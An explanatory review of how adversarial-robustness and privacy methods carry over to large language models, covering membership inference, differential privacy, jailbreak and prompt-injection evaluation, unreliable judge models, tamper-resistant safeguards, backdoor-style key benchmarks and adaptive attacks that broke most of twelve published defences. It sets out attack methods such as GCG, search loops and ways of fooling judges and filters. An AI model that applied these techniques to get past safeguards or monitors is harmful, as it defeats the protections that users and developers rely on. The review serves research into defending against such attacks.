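# Adapting adversarial robustness and privacy analysis to large language models

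## What did the classical analysis assume, and how do language models differ?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of models that someone is trying to fool, corrupt or misuse. Privacy analysis is the study of how much an outsider can learn about a model's training data from the trained model. Researchers in both fields based their definitions on small, single-task models, such as spam filters in the early 2000s and, from about 2013, neural networks that classify images. Many of them now apply the same definitions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

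A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. To train it, a developer runs it on examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives that direction by measuring how fast the loss changes with each weight. An attacker can also use gradients to find changes to the input that raise the loss.

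### The image and the ball around it

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, such as cat and truck. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Under the usual rules, an attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the full range. The altered picture usually looks the same to a person. If a classifier labels an altered cat picture "truck", that picture is an adversarial example. Such rules make up a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

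Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the contest between attacker and developer as one formula. Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, r the attacker's change and S the set of changes that the rules allow:

min over θ of E [ max over r in S of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

E stands for the average over images. The attacker searches S for the change that raises the loss most, which is the part inside the brackets. The developer then looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low, which is the part outside. Mathematicians call a set like S a ball around the image, and a small ball serves as a proxy for the images that look the same as the original.

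An attacker cannot try every change in the ball, so they search for a harmful one step by step. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the weights, move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, bring any pixel that has changed by more than 8/255 back to that limit, and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, the field's standard method. Developers use the same procedure for defense in adversarial training, where they attack each training image and then train on the result. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of 2/255 per image. They estimate that a round of training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

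The score is robust accuracy, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines as the share of test images for which no allowed change produces a wrong label. In practice, researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images the model still labels correctly under every attack. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack could lower the score. Most groups now use the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, and a public leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks the models.

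An ordinary network examined by Salvatore and colleagues correctly labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and 0% under attack. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% under attack in 2017, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024, but the attacks differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 defended models, the best of which scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under attack. That model's robustness comes with lower accuracy on ordinary images, 93.6% compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. On ImageNet, which is harder and has a thousand categories, the best defended model scores 62.12% under attack, even though the attacker's limit on changes to the image is half as large, at 4/255.

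More computing power will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They consider the computation needed to reach that level impractical. They then showed altered images to a small number of people, whose accuracy also levelled off at about 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. So even for images, the ball is an imperfect proxy for changes that preserve the label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also call the small-ball problem "largely unsolved" in *Position*, where their larger claim is that the field is making no progress on language models.

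The classical analysis at least gave researchers a common measure. Groups with rival defences could run the same attack within the same ball of allowed perturbations and compare the accuracy each defence kept. They could also run the attack at full strength, with white-box access, where the attacker sees the weights and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker only sends inputs and reads outputs, and the attack is usually weaker. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and 64% against attackers who had to prepare their images without access to it.

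### The membership game

Privacy researchers borrowed the security game from cryptography. In this game, an imaginary challenger runs an experiment and an adversary makes a guess. Any information that lets the adversary guess better than chance counts as privacy loss. The most common game is membership inference, in which the adversary decides whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with one infection, knowing that a person's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

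Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set out the game in these steps:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some larger population of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side of the coin the challenger picks a record from the training set, on the other a fresh record from the same population.
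3. The adversary receives the record and its correct label, may query the model, and may draw further data from the population.
4. The adversary guesses which way the coin fell.

A blind guess is right half the time. In *SoK*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) compare the many versions of such games in the literature. They measure success by the adversary's advantage, 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1, which is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for a perfect attack. They prefer this to a raw success rate, which can mislead. For example, if an attribute can take only one value, anybody can "infer" it 100% of the time without learning anything.

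Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a simple attack guesses that records with low loss are members of the training set. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 model, it was right 60% of the time. But on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. The 60% average came from recognising non-members. The researchers concluded that papers should report how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging almost no non-members, for instance one in a thousand. Many instead report the AUC, the area under the curve of true against false positive rates, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC averages over all false positive rates, including those too high for a real attacker to use the result.

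Carlini and colleagues' own attack takes more work, because the adversary must first train a number of comparison models ("shadow models"), some with the record in question and some without. The adversary measures each model's loss on that record, which gives two bell curves, one for members of the training set and one for non-members. The adversary then checks which curve better fits the loss of the model under attack. At low false-positive rates, this method found ten times as many members as earlier ones. It assumes that the adversary can train the same kind of model many times. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models to show how the two curves differ from one image to the next.

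### A limit on what one record can change

A failed attack proves little about privacy, because the next attack may succeed. Differential privacy works from the other end. It is a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the output of a computation, whatever the attacker knows or tries. The computation has to involve chance. Call it M, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

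Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε), plus a small slack δ. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, about 2.7 for ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. The slack must be far smaller than one over the number of records. Otherwise, an algorithm that published one randomly chosen person's full record would satisfy the definition.

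An old survey technique illustrates the definition. A researcher wants to know how many people have broken a certain law. Each respondent secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on tails, and on heads flips again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. A guilty person says "yes" with probability 3/4, and an innocent person with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is 0. Suppose an observer thinks guilt and innocence equally likely beforehand and guesses that each respondent's answer is true. The observer will be right three times in four, an advantage of 0.5 on the scale of the membership game, and no other strategy does better. The researcher can still estimate the share of offenders, because the rate of random answers is known.

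Differential privacy limits only the effect of a person's taking part in a dataset. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who never joined the study, and differential privacy does not prevent this. The analyst also has to decide what counts as one record, which is called the privacy unit.

Salem and colleagues recast this definition as a game too. The adversary picks two datasets that differ in one record, the challenger trains on one of them, and the adversary guesses which. Because the adversary chooses the datasets, the game measures the worst case, whereas a game with randomly drawn records measures the average case. To train a neural network with differential privacy, developers usually cap each example's influence on each update and add random noise. According to NIST, the US standards agency, differential privacy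 is relatively mature, and its users include large technology companies and the Census Bureau, but it lacks common standards. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the agency's guidance on how to judge vendors' claims.

### How a language model is built and used

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

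p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A model of this kind is autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on the ones before it. To produce text, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers.

*Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word on huge amounts of text, most of it unlabelled and from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller and more selective data to fit it to a task or to make it polite and cautious. Part of fine-tuning relies on human feedback, in which people rate or correct the model's answers and the developer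 trains it towards the answers they prefer. Few organisations can afford pretraining, so many fine-tune somebody else's pretrained model, sometimes several times.

After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, but the context changes. The context is the model's input text at a given moment. It can include the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and documents or search results that the software has fetched. A model that acts through tools such as a browser, files or email is an agent, and its context also includes whatever the tools return.

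Each of these entry points has its own kind of attack. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user. In poisoning, an attacker changes a model's behaviour by placing chosen examples in its training data. Debar and colleagues distinguish these attacks by how long their effects last. A manipulated prompt affects one session, unless the developer later trains on the conversation, whereas poisoned data changes the model permanently. That change can be a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular word or phrase appears in the input.

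### Seven assumptions and four differences

The classical definitions rest on assumptions that researchers rarely had to state while models were small. Rando and colleagues list most of them: an image classifier has one task, the attacker works within bounds, each record is separate from the others, and the researcher knows the training data, can retrain the model at will and can inspect its internals. The classical formulation also assumes that a single input leads to a single output.

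A week-long seminar in November 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science research, examined the gap between these conditions and language models. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and the other organisers of the seminar (number 25461), lists four differences. First, language models are general-purpose. A network that separates cats from dogs cannot tell a car from an airplane, while users expect a language model to help with any question they can put into words. Second, the scale is new, with hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters. Third, many of the models are proprietary, and the companies that own them sell access. Fourth, people use the models through dialogue.

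The organisers do not match these differences to particular assumptions. The table below does, and some rows belong to more than one.

| Classical assumption | What it looked like | Language models | Difference at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Pick one of ten labels; a wrong label is an error | Free text in reply to almost any request | General purpose |
| Bounded inputs | No pixel moves by more than 8/255 | Any text that fits in the context | General purpose, dialogue |
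| Separate records | One labelled photograph is one record | The same passage recurs on many web pages, whole or in part | Scale |
| Known training data | The researcher holds the training set and a matching test set | Developers rarely publish the training data | Proprietary models, scale |
| Cheap retraining | Hundreds of comparison models, with and without a record | One training run can cost millions of dollars | Scale |
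| Open access | Weights, gradients and training code | Often only a paid interface, which the company may update without notice | Proprietary models |
| One input, one output | A photograph in, a label out | Many turns, tool calls and sampled replies | Dialogue |

Companies choose to keep details of their models secret, and this restricts only outsiders. Debar and colleagues recall that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety in declining to publish the model's size, its training method or how it had assembled the data. OpenAI's own staff had all of that information. Scale, however, also limits developers, who cannot afford to train the largest models a thousand times to see what one document changes, even with access to every file.

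Training data also accounts for less of the private data a model receives than it used to. A working group at the seminar identified four stages at which a language model takes in other people's data: pretraining, fine-tuning, the context of a conversation, and work as an agent with access to a user's files. The membership game covers only the first two, because in the others private text reaches the model after training has ended.

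In a talk at the seminar, Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research, a co-author of the paper on privacy games, described a further difference in how well theory explains the models. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, has had a mathematical theory since the second half of the twentieth century, thanks to Vladimir Vapnik, Alexey Chervonenkis, Leslie Valiant and others. Researchers can use it, for example, to determine how far good performance on the training examples will carry over to new ones from the same source. Cherubin partly credits this theory for the successes of privacy-preserving machine learning and for negative results, such as proofs that nobody can prevent adversarial examples in some domains. In his view, a comparably rich understanding of autoregressive models "seems out of reach for the foreseeable future".

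This is one researcher's forecast, and the older theory did not produce a robust image classifier either. It did provide a way to find out which guarantees are possible. On privacy, Cherubin warns more specifically that language models also behave differently from classical models, and that researchers can make mistakes if they apply the mature results directly to language models.

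## What counts as a successful attack on a model with no single task?

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the model outputs the wrong label, which anyone can check against a list of correct labels. A chatbot has no such list, because most requests have many acceptable replies. A jailbreak succeeds when the chatbot produces the kind of content its developers call harmful and want to prevent. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails, notes that jailbreaks aim to elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause errors. A jailbreak can therefore succeed when the model answers a dangerous question correctly.

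Rando and colleagues base much of their argument on this change. Harmful content has no formal definition, so a person or another model has to judge each case. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that developers also differ in what they allow their models to do. Some benchmarks count copying protected text as a security failure, although some models have no explicit restriction against it and do it without any attack. The overall score then reflects both how well a model resists attacks and what its developer chose to allow.

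Attacks on language models also need no limit on the input. An attacker who swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and gets the label "dog" has achieved nothing, so an attack on an image classifier must leave the picture recognizable as a cat. Bomb-making instructions, however, are harmful whether they follow a short question, a long story or a string of gibberish, so researchers let the attacker write anything. This is slightly too permissive. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing, and the field has no standard rule for excluding such cases.

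Attackers may also alter the model itself. For an image classifier this would be pointless, since anyone can retrain a network to give wrong labels. But someone who wants dangerous information from a language model can retrain it or delete parts of it, and may not care if it gets worse at everything else.

### From refusal phrases to judge models

Early automatic tests searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none. Such a test counts a rambling, useless reply as a success and a reply that refuses and then complies as a failure. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models and read a sample of the confirmed jailbreaks. About a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language, and most of these then supplied what the attacker had asked for.

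Most researchers now use a judge model, a language model that classifies another model's output as harmful or not. They report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attack goals that succeed. But depending on the study, success can mean that the model did not explicitly refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that its reply served the dangerous purpose. Partly because of these differences, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not reproduce some published success rates.

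An invented example shows how much the definition of success matters. Suppose an attacker sends the same 200 harmful requests to a model with no defence, and then with each of two defences. A lenient judge counts every response except a refusal as a success, while a strict judge counts only complete, usable answers.

| Replies to 200 requests | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
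| Refusal | 120 | 160 | 120 |
| Vague or off the point | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Partly useful to the attacker | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Complete and usable | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| **Success rate, lenient judge** | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| **Success rate, strict judge** | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

For the undefended model, the same 200 replies give a success rate of 40% under the lenient judge and 7.5% under the strict one. The choice of judge also changes which defence appears to work. Defence A turns useless replies into refusals, which lowers the success rate only under the lenient judge. Defence B makes two thirds of the dangerous answers useless, but the success rate under the lenient judge stays the same.

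In Franco's results, five judge models from different companies reviewed the replies that a first automatic scorer had flagged, and the share each judge confirmed ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. If one judge's vote is enough, attacks succeeded 10.39% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.91% on the newer Fable 5.1. If all five must agree, the rates are 1.37% for Opus and 4.11% for Fable, so which model looks safer depends on the rule.

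Maple and colleagues try to make such disagreements visible by giving each reply two scores from 0 to 2. One measures whether the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures whether it gives real help. In most categories a 2 on either scale counts as a violation, so a reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it still counts as one.

### Three faults of judges

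Rando and colleagues point out that automated judges fall short of human judgement, that attackers can fool them, and that their errors can overlap with those of the defence being tested.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether automated judges can identify harmful outputs. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and kept outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful. People labeled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437, or 22%, to be harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. Judges are more accurate on outputs in general, because this selection left out most of the plain refusals, which they handle easily. Still, a single flag is weak evidence that an attack worked.

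False alarms inflate success rates most for attacks that make many attempts, since one false alarm is enough to count as a success. One such attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. Let α be the true share of successful attacks, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags. Then, with one reply per request,

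expected success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

One system can look clearly less safe than another even when the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, two systems might each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge might be right on 80% of the replies from each. If it flags 76% of the first system's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, the reported rate of harmful replies is 46%. If it flags 90% of the second system's harmful replies and 30% of its harmless ones, the reported rate is 60%.

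A researcher who knew both error rates could solve the formula for α, but the rates must be measured on replies representative of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues checked their judges against 859 replies labelled by people and found that the judges missed 16.4% of the violating replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, the benchmark would report at least 37.9% of replies as unsafe even if all of them were safe, but it reported only 18.65% under attack. The rates therefore cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole, and researchers cannot use them to correct its results.

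Judges are also open to attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a study by Li and colleagues (2025) of 15 ways to manipulate them. The strongest could make judges label every harmful output as safe. The opposite error can occur unintentionally, because some attack algorithms use a judge's verdict to decide what to try next and may learn to produce text that the judge wrongly flags as harmful.

The third fault arises when a defence filters the model's output with a system that works much like the judge. The filter blocks almost everything the judge would flag, so the measured success rate falls close to zero. Harmful replies that both systems miss still get through, but the score does not count them.

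Adding judges helps only if they make different errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges almost all agreed and were consistently wrong. Franco requires four of five votes, which protects against an error by one judge but not against errors the judges share. No one has checked those results by hand on a large scale.

Even with a perfect judge, researchers must still choose how many attempts count as a single attack and which requests to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The older method got one reply per request, while the new one used the best of 392. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. As for the choice of requests, a well-known set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a question about how adult content creators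 manage their online presence. Of the set's ten prompts on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

### Why usefulness has to be measured too

Attacks on a model that refuses every request have a success rate of 0% under any judge. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". A low success rate can also be ambiguous in less extreme cases. Three of the eight models in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones. The results do not show whether these models recognised the attack, failed to understand the request, or gave unsafe replies that the judges failed to decode.

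Franco's comparison shows that a model can look more robust than another because it replies less often. Under an attack that searches through many rewordings, Opus 4.8 failed on 8.5% of requests and Fable 5 on 5.0%. But across all attempts in the comparison, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% and Fable 5 in only 56.1%. Among the attempts that drew a reply, the search attack succeeded at almost the same rate, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Whether Fable 5's lower reply rate is a strength depends on how often it also fails to answer innocent requests. This is hard to measure because a general-purpose model has an open-ended range of innocent uses that no fixed test set covers.

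When attackers can change the model, its usefulness to them also matters. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on harmful examples, and several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive this. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) reported that its method, TAR, withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) warned that tests of such defences "can easily mislead audiences" about how durable the defences are. Rando and colleagues explain that the tester has to search over changes to the weights, often a space with a thousand times as many dimensions as the input. The tester also has to choose many training settings, and a poor choice makes a weak defence look strong.

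*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. It counted an attack only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful scored 18% on the test, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests but could probably give little real help. Even with the condition, every model, including five with built-in defences, scored above 0.74 on a harm scale from 0 to 1 after at least one attack. The TAR defence lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against 0.45 for the undefended model.

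Resisting tampering also requires more than resisting fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* point to manipulations that use fewer resources and need no further training.

The best defensive result so far comes from removing knowledge instead of training the model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times more than earlier defences. The researchers tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so they did not need a judge to measure this resistance. However, the models could still use the missing information when the prompt contained it.

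### Is the new problem really harder?

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their own position, including that the field has finally turned to the right problem. On this view, small, bounded changes to an image's pixels were only ever a stand-in for real attacks, and studying real attackers means accepting vague definitions. Schwinn and colleagues note that classifiers hardened against such pixel changes failed when researchers altered the colours, added weather effects or placed a printed patch in the scene. Rando and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They think it worthwhile to show that a deployed model can cause clear and immediate harm, even if nobody can quantify it. They ask researchers to state whether each paper documents a real vulnerability or aims at scientific understanding. For the second purpose they want formal problems, because a field that cannot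 solve small, precise problems is unlikely to solve larger, vaguer ones.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. A classifier should answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not others, whereas a language model can be banned from giving instructions for explosives whatever the input. Developers can also screen requests and replies for meaning, and Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge strong results from such filters, whereas detectors of tiny pixel changes mostly failed. Rando and colleagues reply that banned content can be worded in countless ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless questions. They are also wary of defences that look for warning signs inside the model, because similar detectors for adversarial images seemed to work until researchers designed attacks against them. The objection seems right for content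 that takes only a few forms, but most of the content that developers call harmful takes many.

The most practical objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. Franco's results suggest that even the average does not always improve. Under the same two kinds of attack, success rates were 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise. Even Fable 5 gave 426 harmful replies in 15,652 attempts, and a determined attacker may need only one.

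Some developers answer that layers of filters and monitoring can make failures rare enough in practice. Rando and colleagues agree that these defenses protect users, but object that outsiders cannot test how well they work because the systems are complex and secret.

### A smaller problem for text

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to separate robustness from the question of what a model should do. They propose benchmarks that test one kind of harm at a time, on open models that others can rerun. In one, a model is told to use slurs, which software can detect far more reliably than harm in general. In another, a model is trained to withhold a key unless the input contains a hidden trigger.

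*How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at an ICML workshop, starts with the harms that people actually face. It argues that researchers have focused too much on worst-case optimisation and mostly ignored attacks that unfold over a conversation. Many measured "successes" are also artefacts of changing norms. Developers have moved away from judgemental refusals, so a benchmark built on older expectations can count a reply as a successful attack even though current policy allows it.

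A slur benchmark can show whether one attack algorithm beats another, but it provides little evidence of whether users are safer. Studying real harms can help identify which failures matter, although the measured success rates still depend on somebody's judgement.

The hidden key can be turned into a problem almost as precise as the one for images. Suppose a developer trains a model to withhold a random string of 20 characters, k, unless the input contains a trigger. The attacker sees the weights and may put up to m tokens, a, in front of a fixed request, x. The attacker's score is

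max over a with at most m tokens of Pr[ k appears in the reply to a + x ]

The rules also fix the number of replies the attacker may draw and require the model to keep its accuracy on a set of ordinary questions. Checking for the key takes one line of code and no judge, although the rules must specify whether a key spelled backwards counts. If the trigger fits within m tokens, a successful attack is known to exist, so an algorithm that fails to find one is too weak. When an ordinary jailbreak fails, nobody can tell whether the attack was weak or the model was robust.

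Such a problem leaves out most of what makes harm difficult to study. Unlike the key, which has one correct form, dangerous advice can take many forms and be partly right. The attacker has one turn, cannot hide instructions in a document that the model reads, and gains nothing by splitting up the request. Narrowing the task can also favour whatever is easy to score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a smaller benchmark, limited to the 41 kinds of request on which judges did best, but this raised their average accuracy only to 70%, from below 60%. Schwinn and colleagues also concede that people working on real models have found simple rewordings that automatic attacks had missed and that defeated most of the leading models.

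## How can robustness be measured when the strongest attack cannot be computed?

A robustness score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. For image classifiers, researchers can mostly rely on projected gradient descent. It takes little compute, anyone can run it, and *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) notes that image attacks cut accuracy to zero on almost all vision tasks. Attacks on text were much weaker at the time, and language models still have no equally dependable method. A tester can try every practical attack on a language model, fail, and still not know whether a working one exists.

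### Why gradients help less with text

A gradient predicts how a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. Pixels can change slightly, but no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". The first layer of a language model does turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the rest of the model is a smooth function of those numbers. An attacker with white-box access can therefore adjust the embeddings by following the gradient, which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes as relatively trivial. But users can enter only tokens, and the adjusted embeddings rarely match those of real tokens. Rounding them to the nearest token changes the input too much for the gradient's prediction to hold.

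Text attacks therefore use the gradient as a hint about which tokens to swap, then run the model on each candidate to see which swaps help. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), GCG, the best-known method of this kind, uses 500 rounds of 512 model runs each, or 256,000 runs, to find 20 tokens. An image attack can take ten steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 20 tokens can form 10¹⁰⁰ different strings, so even GCG's search covers almost none of them.

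The attacker's goal is also harder to express as a number. An image classifier computes its loss on the correct label anyway, and the attacker simply raises it. To find out whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, an attacker has to generate the reply token by token and then have someone judge it. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) used a proxy instead, the probability that the reply begins with a string t that the attacker has chosen. If x is the request and a is the attacker's added text, the attacker looks for the a that minimises

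L(a) = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, a, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The model can compute this proxy in a single pass. It worked on 2023 chatbots because a model that began a harmful reply tended to continue it. But a model may also begin a harmful reply and then refuse, or open with a refusal and then comply. The latter happened in about a fifth of the jailbreaks that Franco read.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that gradient methods do worse on larger and newer models. These models may be more robust, or the methods may only be worse at finding their weaknesses.

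### What a failed attack proves

Let S(A, D) be the success rate of attack A against defence D. A developer wants to know the highest value of S over all possible attacks, but a test gives the highest value over the attacks that somebody tried:

max over tried A of S(A, D) ≤ max over possible A of S(A, D)

The same inequality holds for images, but years of competition between attackers have given researchers some confidence that the gap between measured and true robustness is small. For text, nobody knows how large the gap is. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, but a defence may survive testing only because the attacks were weak.

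The gap depends heavily on whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static attack comes from a fixed list chosen without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that defence. Image researchers learned to insist on adaptive attacks after many defences withstood static attacks and then broke. Even adaptive attacks sometimes missed weaknesses. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that a later study broke thirteen defences whose authors had already tried adaptive attacks.

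Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *RAISED* when they evaluated a defence against prompt injection that trains models to behave the same whether or not a tool's output contains an injected instruction. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email, banking and travel bookings, and some of the material its tools return contains attack text. The attack success rate on one model fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, but the attacks were static, meaning they were not adapted to the defence.

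Dhouib and colleagues then tried PISmith, a published program that trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero throughout. When every attempt fails, near misses and hopeless attempts earn the same reward, so the program has no basis for improving the attacks. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", left the runs out of their results, and claimed robustness only to static attacks.

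### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In the best-known adaptive tests of language model defences, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using a method they expected to work against each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

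They distinguish three levels of access: white-box access and two kinds of black-box access, in which the attacker sees either the probabilities of each possible token or only the finished text. At every level, the attack follows the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score them by running them against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the candidates, or the method that produces them, and start again.

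The attacks fall into four families, which differ mainly in how they produce candidates.

| Family | Where new candidates come from | What guides the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Token swaps that the gradient suggests | The model's loss |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model that trains on its own results | A score designed for each defence |
| Search | A language model that rewrites earlier candidates | The target's outputs and a second model's rating from 1 to 10 |
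| People | Contestants who write and revise by hand | The agent's visible steps and a pass or fail |

The rating from 1 to 10 lets the search detect partial progress, which deals with the difficulty that stopped PISmith. Gradient attacks were the least reliable of the four, and Nasr and colleagues used one against only one defence. They generally recommend the other three, which work directly on text.

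The search used up to 800 queries per test case on AgentDojo. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, and the last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Method | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
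| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

On Gemini, several of these defences were already weak against the static attack, so not every failure was surprising. PIGuard was the most robust there, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. The defences also did little to slow the attacker. Successful searches against Gemini typically needed 13 queries without a defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard.

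Training a model on known attacks did no better. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, but the search reached 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues compare this to the early history of adversarial training on images, which gave lasting robustness only when developers generated new attacks during training.

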